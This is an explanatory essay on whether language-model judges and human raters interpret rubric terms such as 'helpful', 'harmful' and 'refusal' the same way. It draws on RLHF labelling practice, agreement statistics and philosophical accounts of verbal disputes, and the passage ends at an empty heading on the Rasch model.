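# Do model judges and human raters mean the same thing by rubric terms?

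## How people and models grade with rubrics

A rubric is a set of written criteria for grading an answer. Developers of language models need rubrics because most of what a chatbot writes has no answer key. Advice, for example, can only be better or worse rather than right or wrong, so the grader needs a standard for judging it. Much of that standard is expressed in a few ordinary words. A good reply is helpful and honest, is not harmful, and is not a refusal unless it should be. Words like "helpful" and "harmful" are rubric terms, which a rater has to interpret before grading a reply.

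In training, developers turn grades into a signal that pushes a model towards replies that score well. In evaluation, they count grades to report how a finished model behaves, for instance what share of its replies to dangerous requests were harmful. People once did nearly all of this grading, but language models now do a large part of it. If the grading models interpret "harmful" or "helpful" differently from the people they replaced, the training signal and the reported numbers both shift, even though the rubric hasn't changed.

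A user asks a chatbot whether to put all their retirement savings into one company's shares. The chatbot replies that it cannot give financial advice, then explains that if the company does badly, the savings will lose value and no other holding will make up the loss. Even in this ordinary exchange, it is unclear how each of the four rubric words applies.

### Who the raters are and what they see

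Crowdworkers are people whom a company recruits online, pays by the task or the hour, and usually gives only brief instructions. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) recruited crowdworkers for the AI company Anthropic through two online marketplaces, Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Each worker typed the user's side of a conversation, saw two model replies at every turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one or, in a separate task, the more harmful one. Because the workers wrote the questions themselves, they knew what they had wanted from the replies they graded.

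Experts have either professional knowledge of the subject or long training in a labelling scheme, and someone with one may well lack the other. The raters for *JudgmentBench* (2026) were practising lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience. They scored pieces of legal work against an expert-written rubric on some tasks and compared the pieces in pairs on others. A financial adviser reading the retirement reply would know where general information ends and regulated advice begins, while most crowdworkers would have to guess.

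A judge is a general language model prompted to grade answers against a rubric. It receives only the text of its instructions, the user's question, and one or two replies. The harmlessness prompt in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) is typical of short prompts. It tells the judge to act as an expert rater and lists three questions to consider, the last of which is whether the reply gives "sensitive or consequential advice without modesty or care". The judge then answers YES or NO. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces an influential prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. That prompt lists six qualities, starting with helpfulness, and defines none of them. It devotes more words to biases the judge should avoid, such as favouring the longer answer or the one that comes first.

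Developers fine-tune safety classifiers only to label text as safe, unsafe or a refusal, so the classifiers' standards come largely from the labelled examples in their training data. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a safety test from an industry consortium, uses specialised evaluator models to determine which of a chatbot's replies count as violations.

Raters' background knowledge seems to affect how they apply a rubric. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared model judges with human raters and found that they agreed most closely when the rubric described something visible in the text. When a grade depended on background knowledge, every language-model judge differed from the human raters in the same direction. One rubric was for essays by learners of English. Raters who have read many such essays may take "cohesive" to mean cohesive for a learner,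 while a judge applies the criterion as written. This explanation is plausible, but the study could not separate it from others, such as a tendency among judges to avoid giving top marks.

Human raters also don't share a single standard for model judges to meet. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a test in which 165 American crowdworkers used the same codebook as the other raters, with copying and pasting disabled to discourage them from using a chatbot. Language models agreed with the study's human coders more than the crowdworkers did.

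### From intuitions to written rubrics

The 2022 Anthropic data became a standard source of human labels for "helpful" and "harmful", but Bai and colleagues deliberately left the meaning of both words open. They wanted to test a training method, not prescribe definitions. They also thought human feedback was most valuable where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. So they largely let workers use their own intuitions, and hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for the lack of checking. But at one stage roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data, and Anthropic chose which workers to keep by the quality of their writing, without checking how far their labels agreed.

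Anthropic did give the workers some guidance on helpfulness. It told them that "lying isn't helpful", that the assistant should help as a friend or a subject expert would, and that it should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. On important or sensitive questions, the assistant should be even humbler and encourage the user to seek expert advice. One worked example concerns the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. A reply that invents an exact fare is "terrible", and a reply that says it can't search the internet and so can't help is good. A reply that admits the same limit but then offers a rough estimate of a few hundred dollars is better. The retirement reply also follows an "I can't" with something useful, so a worker who had learned from this example would probably rate it well.

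Workers got less guidance on harm. They had to provoke the model into saying obnoxious, offensive or harmful things and then pick the worse of two replies. They had no definition of harm, and *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) later found that their ideas of it varied widely. A message to selected workers suggested that they ask the model for vital information and treat factual errors, or at least confident ones, as harmful. For workers who followed that suggestion, "harmful" included some of the errors that "honest" was meant to cover.

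Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues called this agreement poor, though they suspected that the sample was unrepresentative.

Models took over part of the work within the year. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness but had a model label harmlessness. As Lambert describes the method, the model is given a prompt, two replies and a written principle, and picks the reply that better fits the principle. Cost explains much of the later shift to model grading. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a capable model costs less than a cent.

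Rubrics then grew longer. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes a general move towards breaking overall quality into finer criteria, partly so that people can see what a judge is grading. Lambert gives a ten-item rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. The first item requires the reply to contain exactly five, which anyone can check by counting. A later item requires the language to be engaging and "stimulates curiosity", which the judge has to interpret about as much as "helpful".

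### The retirement reply under four words

A reply that opens by declining and then does much of what the user wanted may or may not count as a refusal. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a document on how its models should behave, distinguishes refusal from "safe completion", roughly a reply that helps as far as it safely can. A rater who had both labels would probably choose safe completion, but one who had only a box marked "refusal" would have to decide whether the opening or the rest of the reply counts for more.

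Whether the reply is helpful depends on what the user needed. They now have the most important fact for their decision, but not a yes or a no, and the model never asked about their age or other savings. Anthropic's 2022 instructions give conflicting guidance here. A friend would simply have said "don't", while the advice about sensitive questions favours modesty and referring the user to an expert. The reply is modest but doesn't refer the user to an expert.

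Published standards for harm conflict. MLCommons counts financial advice as a violation when it carries no disclaimer. The retirement reply says "I cannot give financial advice", which looks like a disclaimer, so it passes. But MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* describes the same benchmark as testing whether a model gives such advice without at least pointing the user to further advice. The reply includes no such referral, so on a strict reading it fails. Bloomberg's (2025) risk categories for finance are stricter still, because they include answers to whether someone should buy, sell or hold a financial instrument, with no exemption for disclaimers. The reply describes how a single share can ruin a pensioner, which is close to answering "no", so it could fail this standard too.

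Raters could also disagree about "cannot". The model is able to produce financial advice and has nearly done so. It is held back by training, or by a rule such as "Provide information without giving regulated advice", which thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists among OpenAI's guidelines. A strict rater could call the sentence false. A more relaxed rater would point out that a bank clerk who says "I can't advise you on that" is not lying, because "can't" in ordinary English also covers what a person isn't allowed to do.

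The four labels are also linked. The same sentence clears the reply of harm under the disclaimer rule, makes it look like a refusal, and could lead a rater to call it dishonest. Removing it would make the reply more helpful and more honest by most readings, but also a violation under MLCommons' first description.

### How comparisons train a reward model

A reward model scores answers, and developers use its scores to train another model. It usually starts as an ordinary language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Its training data are comparisons: a prompt, the reply a rater chose, and the reply the rater rejected. Nobody says what number a reply deserves. In the standard method, which Lambert sets out, the gap between two scores serves as a prediction of the rater's choice. If replies A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers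 A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two replies score equally, the reward model predicts an even split. If reply A scores 1 point higher, the model predicts that A wins about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the model so that chosen replies score higher than rejected ones, with the largest corrections where its predictions were most wrong. Bai and colleagues began with about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm. Once the reward model predicts choices reasonably well, a second model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the second model more likely to write high-scoring replies.

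Fitting scores to raters' choices discards the reasons for those choices. Suppose raters compare the retirement reply with a blunt "No, spread it across a fund", and 60% prefer the blunt one. The best-fitting gap between the two replies' scores is about 0.4. The gap would be the same if every rater mildly preferred bluntness, or if 60% firmly regarded the first reply as a refusal while 40% firmly regarded the second as unlicensed advice. Bai and colleagues also discarded comparisons in which the worker had expressed only the weakest preference, and weighted all the others equally. That probably left fewer borderline cases, where competent raters who know the rubric can differ.

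Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call the latitude that raters have here "alignment discretion". In their example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A rater might want the reply to be accurate, to send the user to a doctor, or to calm them down. All three aims are reasonable, and the rater's choice of reply depends on how they rank them, but the recorded choice doesn't show that ranking.

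Developers can also skip the comparisons and use a judge's rubric scores directly as the reward. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges. The choice of judge alone made the resulting models' scores differ substantially.

### A rater's own view or a fixed rule

Nobody can say that a judge has mislabelled the retirement reply without knowing what a correct label would be. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of labelling. In own-view labelling, which the paper calls descriptive, raters report what they personally think. In fixed-rule labelling, which it calls prescriptive, raters apply one belief written into the guidelines, whether or not they share it.

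To show the difference, they recruited 60 crowdworkers in Britain, randomly divided them into three groups of 20, and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They chose posts on which earlier raters had split two to one, so disagreement was likely. The last column below is Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce.

| What the group received | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
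|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Surprisingly, the raters in the third row, who had a short definition to apply (abuse aimed at a protected group), agreed no better than people giving their personal opinions. They also tended to split over the same posts, which suggests that they relied on their own views. This is only one experiment on one contested word, and it used deliberately difficult posts. Still, the three-question harmlessness prompt from 2024 is much closer in length to that short definition than to detailed guidelines.

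When raters give their own views, a divided vote can reflect real disagreement, and a post or reply that splits them 60 to 40 has no single correct label. A judge can then predict the majority, estimate the split, or imitate a particular group. When raters apply a fixed rule, a divided vote means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear. The majority can be wrong, and a judge that disagrees with most of the human raters may have applied the rule correctly.

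The 2022 data falls between the two. Workers were given some hints but mostly gave their own views, and training then treated each choice as the right answer. Röttger and colleagues warn against such a middle ground, where labels neither survey opinion properly nor encode one consistent standard. Anthropic's approach can fairly be defended, since training a reward model to predict what these workers prefer is a legitimate use of their opinions. That defence is weaker once other people treat the labels as a record of what is harmful.

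Fixed rules also fail to settle some cases. Röttger and colleagues accept that no guidelines cover every case, and that raters fill the gaps with personal judgement. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about model judges: a policy may define harmful content clearly and still leave a wide range of texts that may or may not be harmful enough to count. MLCommons' disclaimer rule looks mechanical, but someone applying it to the retirement reply must still decide whether "I cannot give financial advice" is a disclaimer attached to advice or a statement that no advice is coming.

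## What it takes to mean the same thing

One rater marks the retirement reply harmful and another marks it safe. They may mean different things by "harmful". They may also mean the same thing but disagree about how risky a single company's shares are, or one of them may have misread the reply. We would need more evidence than the labels to infer that their meanings differ.

### Four ways to differ over a word

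Raters who use the same term can differ in how they rank cases, where they set thresholds, how they weigh the parts of the concept, or which kinds of case they think it covers. Suppose two raters grade chatbot replies about money for harm. They rank the replies differently if one thinks recommending a payday loan is more harmful than a reply about retirement, and the other thinks the reverse.

Suppose instead that the model judge and the human rater put every reply in the same order, from harmless to ruinous. Their labels can still differ because they have different thresholds for "harmful". One might start using the label at a casual tip about shares, and the other only at advice to remortgage a house and bet the proceeds.

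When a concept has parts, raters can weight them differently. Two raters may both think that harm depends on how likely a loss is and how large it would be, but if one cares mostly about likelihood and the other about size, they will disagree about a small chance of ruin. Raters can also draw a concept's boundaries differently, so that they disagree about what counts at all. If a reply mocks the user for having saved so little but causes no financial loss, a rater who counts humiliation as harm will mark it, while one who counts only financial loss won't, however low their threshold is.

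Raters who differ in weights or boundaries usually rank cases differently. But if two raters differ only in threshold, they can rank every case identically and still disagree about a large share of the labels. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that score essays, argues that agreement statistics alone don't justify replacing purpose-built scoring systems with model judges. A school that places pupils by a cut-off score needs to know the rater's threshold, which rank agreement doesn't reveal.

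Written rubrics often don't specify how to weight their criteria. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gives an example in which response A beats response B by 0.70 to 0.30 under one set of weights, and B wins by the same margin under another. The rubric permits both sets and any weights in between. A judge that declares a winner anyway has added an unstated premise, which the paper calls "silent value completion". The judge and a human rater may still reach the same verdict, but the rubric isn't the reason they agree.

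Judges seem to weight the same attributes differently. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fitted weights for 87 attributes of a reply to predict each judge's overall verdicts. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, while its successor, Gemma-4-31B, gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness. Fitted weights describe a pattern in the verdicts, so the weight on empathy could partly reflect something that tends to accompany it.

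### Ambiguous words and vague words

A word is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings, and vague if a meaning has no clear boundary. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* uses "harmful" as an example of both. It is ambiguous because it can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, among other things. It is also vague because, even after a rater settles on emotional harm, it is unclear how upsetting a reply has to be to count. "Tall" is only vague, since everyone knows it refers to height but there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall.

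Ambiguous terms tend to produce differences in boundary, and vague terms tend to produce differences in threshold. A rubric can remove an ambiguity by naming the intended sense, for example by telling raters to count only financial loss. Vagueness is harder to remove. "Serious financial loss" is still vague, and "more than a tenth of the user's savings" is precise but few raters could work it out from a chat. Rewriting a rubric may therefore help raters agree on which kinds of harm count but not on how much harm is enough.

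The item being rated can be unclear, as well as the rubric term. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, call a rating task ambiguous when it gives too little information to identify one interpretation. The retirement question is ambiguous in this sense because the user could be 25 with a few hundred pounds or 64 with a lifetime's savings, and the same reply is more dangerous for the second person. Because of ambiguity or vagueness, some items have more than one correct label. In the paper's simulation, evaluations that assumed a single correct label underestimated the model's performance.

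### From different labels to different meanings

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, counts a dispute as verbal when the parties disagree about what some word means and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. He retells William James's story of a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel, though they all agree about who moved where. Once somebody separates two senses of "go round", they have nothing left to argue about.

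It isn't enough that two people apply a word to different things. Chalmers's example is a pair who disagree about whether O.J. Simpson is a murderer. They would write different lists of murderers, but they can mean exactly the same by "murderer" and differ about what happened. In the same way, a record of which replies each rater marked harmful doesn't settle what either of them means. To get from the labels to the meanings, an argument has to run roughly like this:

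1. The two raters gave the same reply different labels.
2. Each of them would give the same label again.
3. They had the same relevant knowledge, both of the reply and of the world.
4. Each label depended on the quality that the word names, and not on a surface feature such as length.
5. The form allowed both raters to record what they thought.
6. Therefore the remaining explanation is that they understand the word differently.

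The labels establish only the first premise. One way to test the rest is to avoid the disputed word and ask raters about everything else, such as whether a typical reader of the retirement reply would buy the shares or understand the risk. If the raters agree on all such questions and still split over "harmful", they probably mean different things by the word. If they disagree about what the reader would do, they have a factual dispute. The method works less well on a model judge, whose answers to these questions may have little to do with how it arrived at the label.

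By this test, a difference in threshold is a difference in meaning. Chalmers treats an argument over whether someone is tall as verbal when both speakers know the person's height but, for instance, one means tall for an academic and the other means tall for a basketball player. The essay judges may have differed from human raters in the same way, by applying "cohesive" at face value while the raters took it to mean cohesive for a learner. In conversation, where little depends on the cut-off, it is reasonable to say that people with slightly different cut-offs for "tall" share the concept. In grading, the label goes into the training data or the safety report, so the cut-off has consequences whether or not the concept counts as shared.

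Psychometrics, the study of mental tests, has a more formal version of the question. A test has measurement invariance between two groups if its items measure the same thing in both. In a common model, a score on item $i$ is

$$x_i = \nu_i + \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\eta$ is the underlying quality, $\lambda_i$ (the loading) is how strongly the item reflects it, $\nu_i$ is a fixed starting level and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) applies this to personality tests that researchers give to language models. If the loadings or the starting levels differ between models and people, strong invariance fails. If only the loadings match, a weaker form survives.

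The same idea can be applied to graders by treating the criteria in a rubric as the items. Equal loadings would mean that people and model judges connect the criteria to overall quality in the same way, and unequal starting levels would mean that one group scores more generously. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which compares human and model ratings of hate speech using a related method called the Rasch model, likewise treats a divergence between the two scales as a sign that the scores mean different things.

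### Random error, missing knowledge and surface features

Random error is the easiest rival explanation to test, because a rater who is guessing won't reliably give the same score twice. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open-weight judges score 300 replies from 0 to 100, three times each, with the same rubric. LLaMA-3-8B gave identical scores all three times for 97.3% of the replies, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%. But their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average score of nine human annotators. The annotators' scores correlated at 0.97 with one another, so careless annotation can't explain much of the disagreement either.

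Part of the gap was that the judges scored the replies higher than people did, LLaMA by 23 points on average and Qwen by almost 10. But adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation, so the judges must also have differed from people in some other way, most likely in how they ranked the replies. The judges are old and small, and the replies came from an even smaller model, so we probably can't infer much about current systems from these figures.

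Getting the same verdict from a judge repeatedly is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) ran 17 open-weight judges with random sampling switched off, and they note that further runs would not be independent. A judge with those settings will repeat a mistake as reliably as a sound verdict.

Missing knowledge is harder to rule out as a cause of disagreement. A rater who doesn't know that a certain dose of a common painkiller damages the liver may call a reply recommending it safe, even though the rater means the same thing by "harmful" as a pharmacist does. If the rater changes the label after learning about the liver damage, the disagreement was about medicine rather than the meaning of "harmful".

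A related problem is whether raters can check the quality a term names. Cong and colleagues compared their judges with eight people, three of them experts, on 1,600 machine-written news summaries. They estimated each summary's quality and each rater's threshold, then measured how far the actual scores were from those the estimates predicted. They called a case hard for a group if this gap was larger than the group's median. For consistency, which concerns whether a summary matches its source article, 74.7% of cases were hard for the judges and 50.8% for the people. For coherence, the figures were 34.8% for the judges and 57.3% for the people.

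"Consistency" has a fairly clear definition, but applying it means checking each claim in the summary against the article. The judges' scattered consistency scores seem to reflect trouble with checking more than a different idea of consistency. Cong and colleagues didn't test that explanation directly, and people's trouble with coherence could have several causes, including that "coherence" is a vaguer word.

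Raters can also rely on a surface feature that usually accompanies the quality they are supposed to judge. A judge that calls every reply containing "I cannot" a refusal will be right much of the time. An experimenter could test for this by changing only the opening of the retirement reply, for example to "Here are some general points", and checking whether the label changes. The result would be hard to interpret for "refusal", because some people may think an explicit "I cannot" is part of what makes a reply a refusal.

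The effect of length on "helpful" is a clearer case, since hardly anyone thinks padding is helpful. In JudgeProfile's analysis, wordier replies tended to win in one reference dataset, Nectar, and lose in another, PPE Best-of-K. A judge that simply favours long replies would therefore score better on Nectar than on PPE Best-of-K, and neither score would show how it understands "helpful".

### What agreement shows, and Cohen's kappa

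Inferring a shared meaning from matching labels is no safer. A rater who counts only physical injury as harm and a rater who counts any distress will both label instructions for making nerve gas harmful, and both will pass a bread recipe. They differ only on replies that distress someone without injuring anyone. If a test set of 100 replies contains two of those, the raters will agree on at least 98 of the 100, and users of the test will learn almost nothing about the difference.

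Raw agreement is especially misleading when one label is rare. If two raters each label three of 100 answers unsafe and the rest safe, but never label the same answer unsafe, they still agree on 94% of the answers.

| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: safe** | 94 | 3 |
| **Rater A: unsafe** | 3 | 0 |

They agree on 94 answers out of 100. Cohen's kappa compares that figure with the agreement to expect if each rater had used the same number of each label but handed them out at random:

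$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Both raters would say "safe" by chance with probability 0.97 × 0.97 and "unsafe" with probability 0.03 × 0.03, which add up to $p_e$ = 0.9418. So kappa is (0.94 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418), or about −0.03. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, so these raters agreed slightly less than expected by chance. If each rater had instead called half the answers unsafe and they had still agreed on 94, kappa would have been 0.88.

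Kappa is also unstable when a label is rare. If the two raters had agreed on one unsafe answer, with their totals unchanged, kappa would have risen from −0.03 to 0.31. Because a single item can change the conclusion about a judge, a safety test with three unsafe answers is too small to support a conclusion.

Kappa also doesn't identify the kind of disagreement. Suppose rater A marks 10 answers out of 100 as unsafe, and rater B marks the same 10 plus 20 more. Raw agreement is 80% and kappa is 0.41. If each rater instead marks 20 answers and they share only 10, raw agreement is still 80% and kappa is 0.38. The first pair could rank the answers the same way and differ only in threshold. The second pair can't differ in threshold alone, because each rater marks 10 answers that the other doesn't. The full table shows this difference, which is a good reason to publish it alongside kappa.

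Agreement also depends on whose answers the raters are grading. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two model judges on 2,793 pairs of verdicts about the output of three AI research tools. The judges agreed 82.9% of the time on the clearly weakest tool (kappa 0.65) and 75.4% of the time on the top-ranked one (kappa 0.40). The paper attributes this to both judges spotting the same unmet criteria in the weak output. If so, a developer who checks a judge against people on poor answers and then uses it to grade good ones will probably overestimate how well it does.

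Model judges and human raters can agree fairly well about quality but disagree about which cases are hard to score. When Cong and colleagues compared only expert annotators and the seven largest model judges, the two groups' rankings of the summaries correlated at 0.69, but their rankings of which cases were hard to score correlated at only 0.09.

### Items with more than one reasonable label

A reply calls a politician a clown, and the rubric asks whether the reply is toxic, yes or no. A careful rater may think both answers are defensible but still has to choose one. If human raters chose "no" when unsure and a model judge chose "yes", their labels would differ on every such item, even if they understood "toxic" identically and agreed about which cases are unclear.

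Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this condition rating indeterminacy. The usual way to validate a judge is to have several people choose one label each, combine their choices into a single correct label, and count how often the judge matches it. This partly measures whether the judge breaks ties the way the human raters happened to. Guerdan and colleagues instead let raters select a response set, meaning every label they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges picked with the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those picked with response sets.

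In an earlier version of the same work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) separate three sources of variation in human labels. Raters may interpret the item differently, make mistakes, or have to choose between labels they consider equally reasonable. They prove that when each rater chooses only one label, the choices don't reveal how many raters found both reasonable, even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose 60% of raters say the clown reply isn't toxic. Like the 60% preference for the blunt retirement reply, that could reflect firm disagreement. But it could also be that 20% firmly believe the reply isn't toxic, while the other 80% think either label would do and split evenly. In that case most raters agree that the reply is borderline.

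In their simulations, adding a "maybe" option to a yes-or-no form made one rating per item enough to pick judges as good as those picked with three ratings per item without it. Human rating errors mattered less than expected, even when 30% of the ratings contained one, because they affect the comparison for every judge alike and so change the judges' ranking less.

Even if raters find both labels reasonable for the clown reply, someone still has to decide whether to block it. Guerdan and colleagues use a cut-off, counting a reply as toxic if at least a chosen share of raters include "toxic" among the reasonable labels. A rater in a hurry could tick both boxes to avoid thinking. But the cut-off makes the decision about borderline cases explicit and leaves it to whoever sets the policy, instead of letting it depend on how the particular raters break ties.

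### When judges agree with each other

Developers often run several judges and treat their agreement as a sign that the scores are sound. The judges could agree because they all recognise quality, or because similar training has given them the same blind spots. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tried to tell these explanations apart by comparing agreement among judges, among people, and between judges and people.

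Their most informative data came from a benchmark of questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five model judges, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored the same 1,182 answers on three rubrics. The study classes linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (invented content) as subjective. The third rubric, task quality, concerns constraints that a rater can verify. The table gives average correlations between pairs of raters, and its last column shows judge–human agreement divided by human–human agreement.

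| Rubric | Judge–judge | Human–human | Judge–human | Share of human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

On the two subjective rubrics, the judges agreed with each other about as well as people agreed with each other, but they agreed with people much less. Most of that gap disappeared on task quality, where the answers, judges and people were the same, so the judges weren't simply bad at grading answers in these languages. But even on task quality, they agreed more with each other than with people.

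Different thresholds don't explain the pattern. Mukherjee and colleagues adjusted each judge's scores to have the same distribution as the human ones, and the results barely changed. Using a second benchmark on community health, they also found no sign that judges favoured answers from their own model family. The remaining explanations are differences in weights and boundaries, and missing knowledge. "Hallucinations" is an odd term to class as subjective, since whether an answer invents a fact is a factual matter, and a local rater may know better than a model judge which clinics exist.

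Judge–human and human–human agreement also have to be measured the same way. The average of several people's scores is less noisy than one person's, so a judge will correlate better with the average. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compares its judge with the average of three raters but compares the raters with one another in pairs, which favors the judge. From the resulting correlations of 0.301 and 0.298, it concludes that the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. When Mukherjee and colleagues switched from individual raters to the average on task quality, judge–human agreement rose from 0.418 to 0.519, above the agreement between humans.

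A matched comparison measured each judge and one held-out person against the average of the other two people. Correlations are given as angles, with 0° for perfect agreement and 90° for none. On linguistic acceptability, individual judges were on average 75.4° from the human reference, and the held-out person was 64.4° from it. Averaging all five judges reduced the angle to 67.6°, and by extrapolation an unlimited number of similar judges would reach 66.5°. For hallucinations, that limit was 64.6°, compared with 63.8° for the held-out person.

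Mukherjee and colleagues emphasise that, by their extrapolation, no panel of these judges, however large, would match a single person on either subjective rubric. The remaining gaps are small, though, at about 2° and 1°. Much of the original gap seems to come from quirks of individual judges, which averaging removes. But comparing a panel of judges with one person favours the judges, because a panel of people would improve with averaging too.

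The health benchmark gives starker evidence, but it is harder to interpret. When 14 model judges chose the better of two answers, chance-corrected agreement was 0.445 among the judges and 0.128 between judges and human annotators. The data pooled ratings from 15 annotators without identifying who gave each one, so nobody can tell how well the annotators agreed with each other. If they agreed poorly, no judge could have matched them well.

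The size of the effect also varied widely by language. On the everyday-life benchmark, judge–judge agreement exceeded judge–human agreement by 0.227 in Bengali but by only 0.005 in Telugu. The contrast between subjective and checkable terms depends on a single checkable rubric. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether judges miss qualities that people care about or notice them but give them less weight. Only the second would be a difference in what the judges mean by the rubric's words. Separating the two would require asking people and judges about each quality separately.

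## Harmful, unsafe and hateful

Many studies compare how people and models judge harm, but they use several words that differ in meaning. A text is harmful if it damages someone or makes damage more likely. It is offensive if it insults or upsets people. It violates a policy if it breaks a written rule, whatever its effects. "Unsafe" has no settled meaning and often covers whatever the makers of a dataset wanted to catch. A courteous, accurate guide to poisoning a reservoir is harmful but not offensive. A joke about bald men can be offensive and do almost no harm. A sound tip to sell a failing share may help the user, but it breaks Bloomberg's rule against telling people what to buy or sell.

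Researchers also define these words differently. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, gave six models and 34 crowdworkers identical definitions for labelling posts about the 2024 American election. Their definition of hate speech includes false statements that damage a person's reputation, so it covers a post that falsely accuses a candidate of taking bribes. Jo and Wojcieszak (2025), in *MetaHarm*, count gameplay videos and celebrity gossip as harmful. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, noticed that in an earlier comparison people had applied narrow criteria for hate speech, while models had used a broader definition that included rude and unreasonable language. Because the two groups were answering different questions, their disagreement is poor evidence of how either understands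 the term.

### Harm in the request and harm in the reply

If a user asks how to build a pipe bomb and the chatbot declines, the request is harmful but the reply isn't. A rater who has to give the whole exchange one label could defend either choice. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out that many safety datasets include both the request and the reply but only one label.

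Oesterling and colleagues looked for this confusion in 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot. Each conversation had safety labels from 123 people, who were asked to judge the chatbot's reply, and a reference label from safety experts. People often misreport their reasons, so the researchers inferred them from the labels. A small language model first marked which concepts appeared in each conversation, such as the user asking for advice or the chatbot asking a follow-up question. For each rater, a program then searched for short rules that predicted the "unsafe" labels. One rule might be that a conversation is unsafe if the user states a falsehood and the chatbot changes the subject. Rules that fitted a rater's labels but not the experts' showed where the two differed.

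As a check, the researchers had GPT-4o label texts twice, once told to treat weapons as safe and once to treat drugs as safe. The fitted rules recovered the difference.

Some human raters marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user behaved harmfully, even if the chatbot replied well. They had probably misunderstood the task, so their labels don't show that they meant something unusual by "unsafe". Two other patterns look more like disagreements about the word. Some raters thought the chatbot should refuse or correct the user, and marked it unsafe for changing the subject. Others objected when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, presumably because a question invites the user to continue. The experts had labelled these replies safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover either case. In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot spoke warmly about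 nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call that unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

Model judges disagree at a similar level of detail. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label replies about drugs and weapons from a widely used dataset with no detailed guidelines. Each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the replies.

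A rubric can avoid the confusion between request and reply by scoring them separately. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) did this with six judges in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. The judges first rated each request as safe, unsafe or dual-use, meaning it has both innocent and dangerous uses. No judge rated more than about 7% of requests about violence, crime or self-harm as safe. The judges disagreed more about requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about a person, such as an estimate of their credit score. Llama-3.3-70B rated 81% of these requests as safe, and Gemma-3-27B rated 13% as safe.

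Much of that gap came from the middle category, which Gemma chose for 59% of the requests. The share labelled unsafe also varied, from about 1% for one judge to 29% for another. Claude Haiku 4.5's labels best show why the two scores need to be separate. It labelled 73% of these requests safe but most of the replies to them unsafe. These labels are consistent because a person may reasonably ask for something that a chatbot shouldn't provide.

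### The many-facet Rasch model

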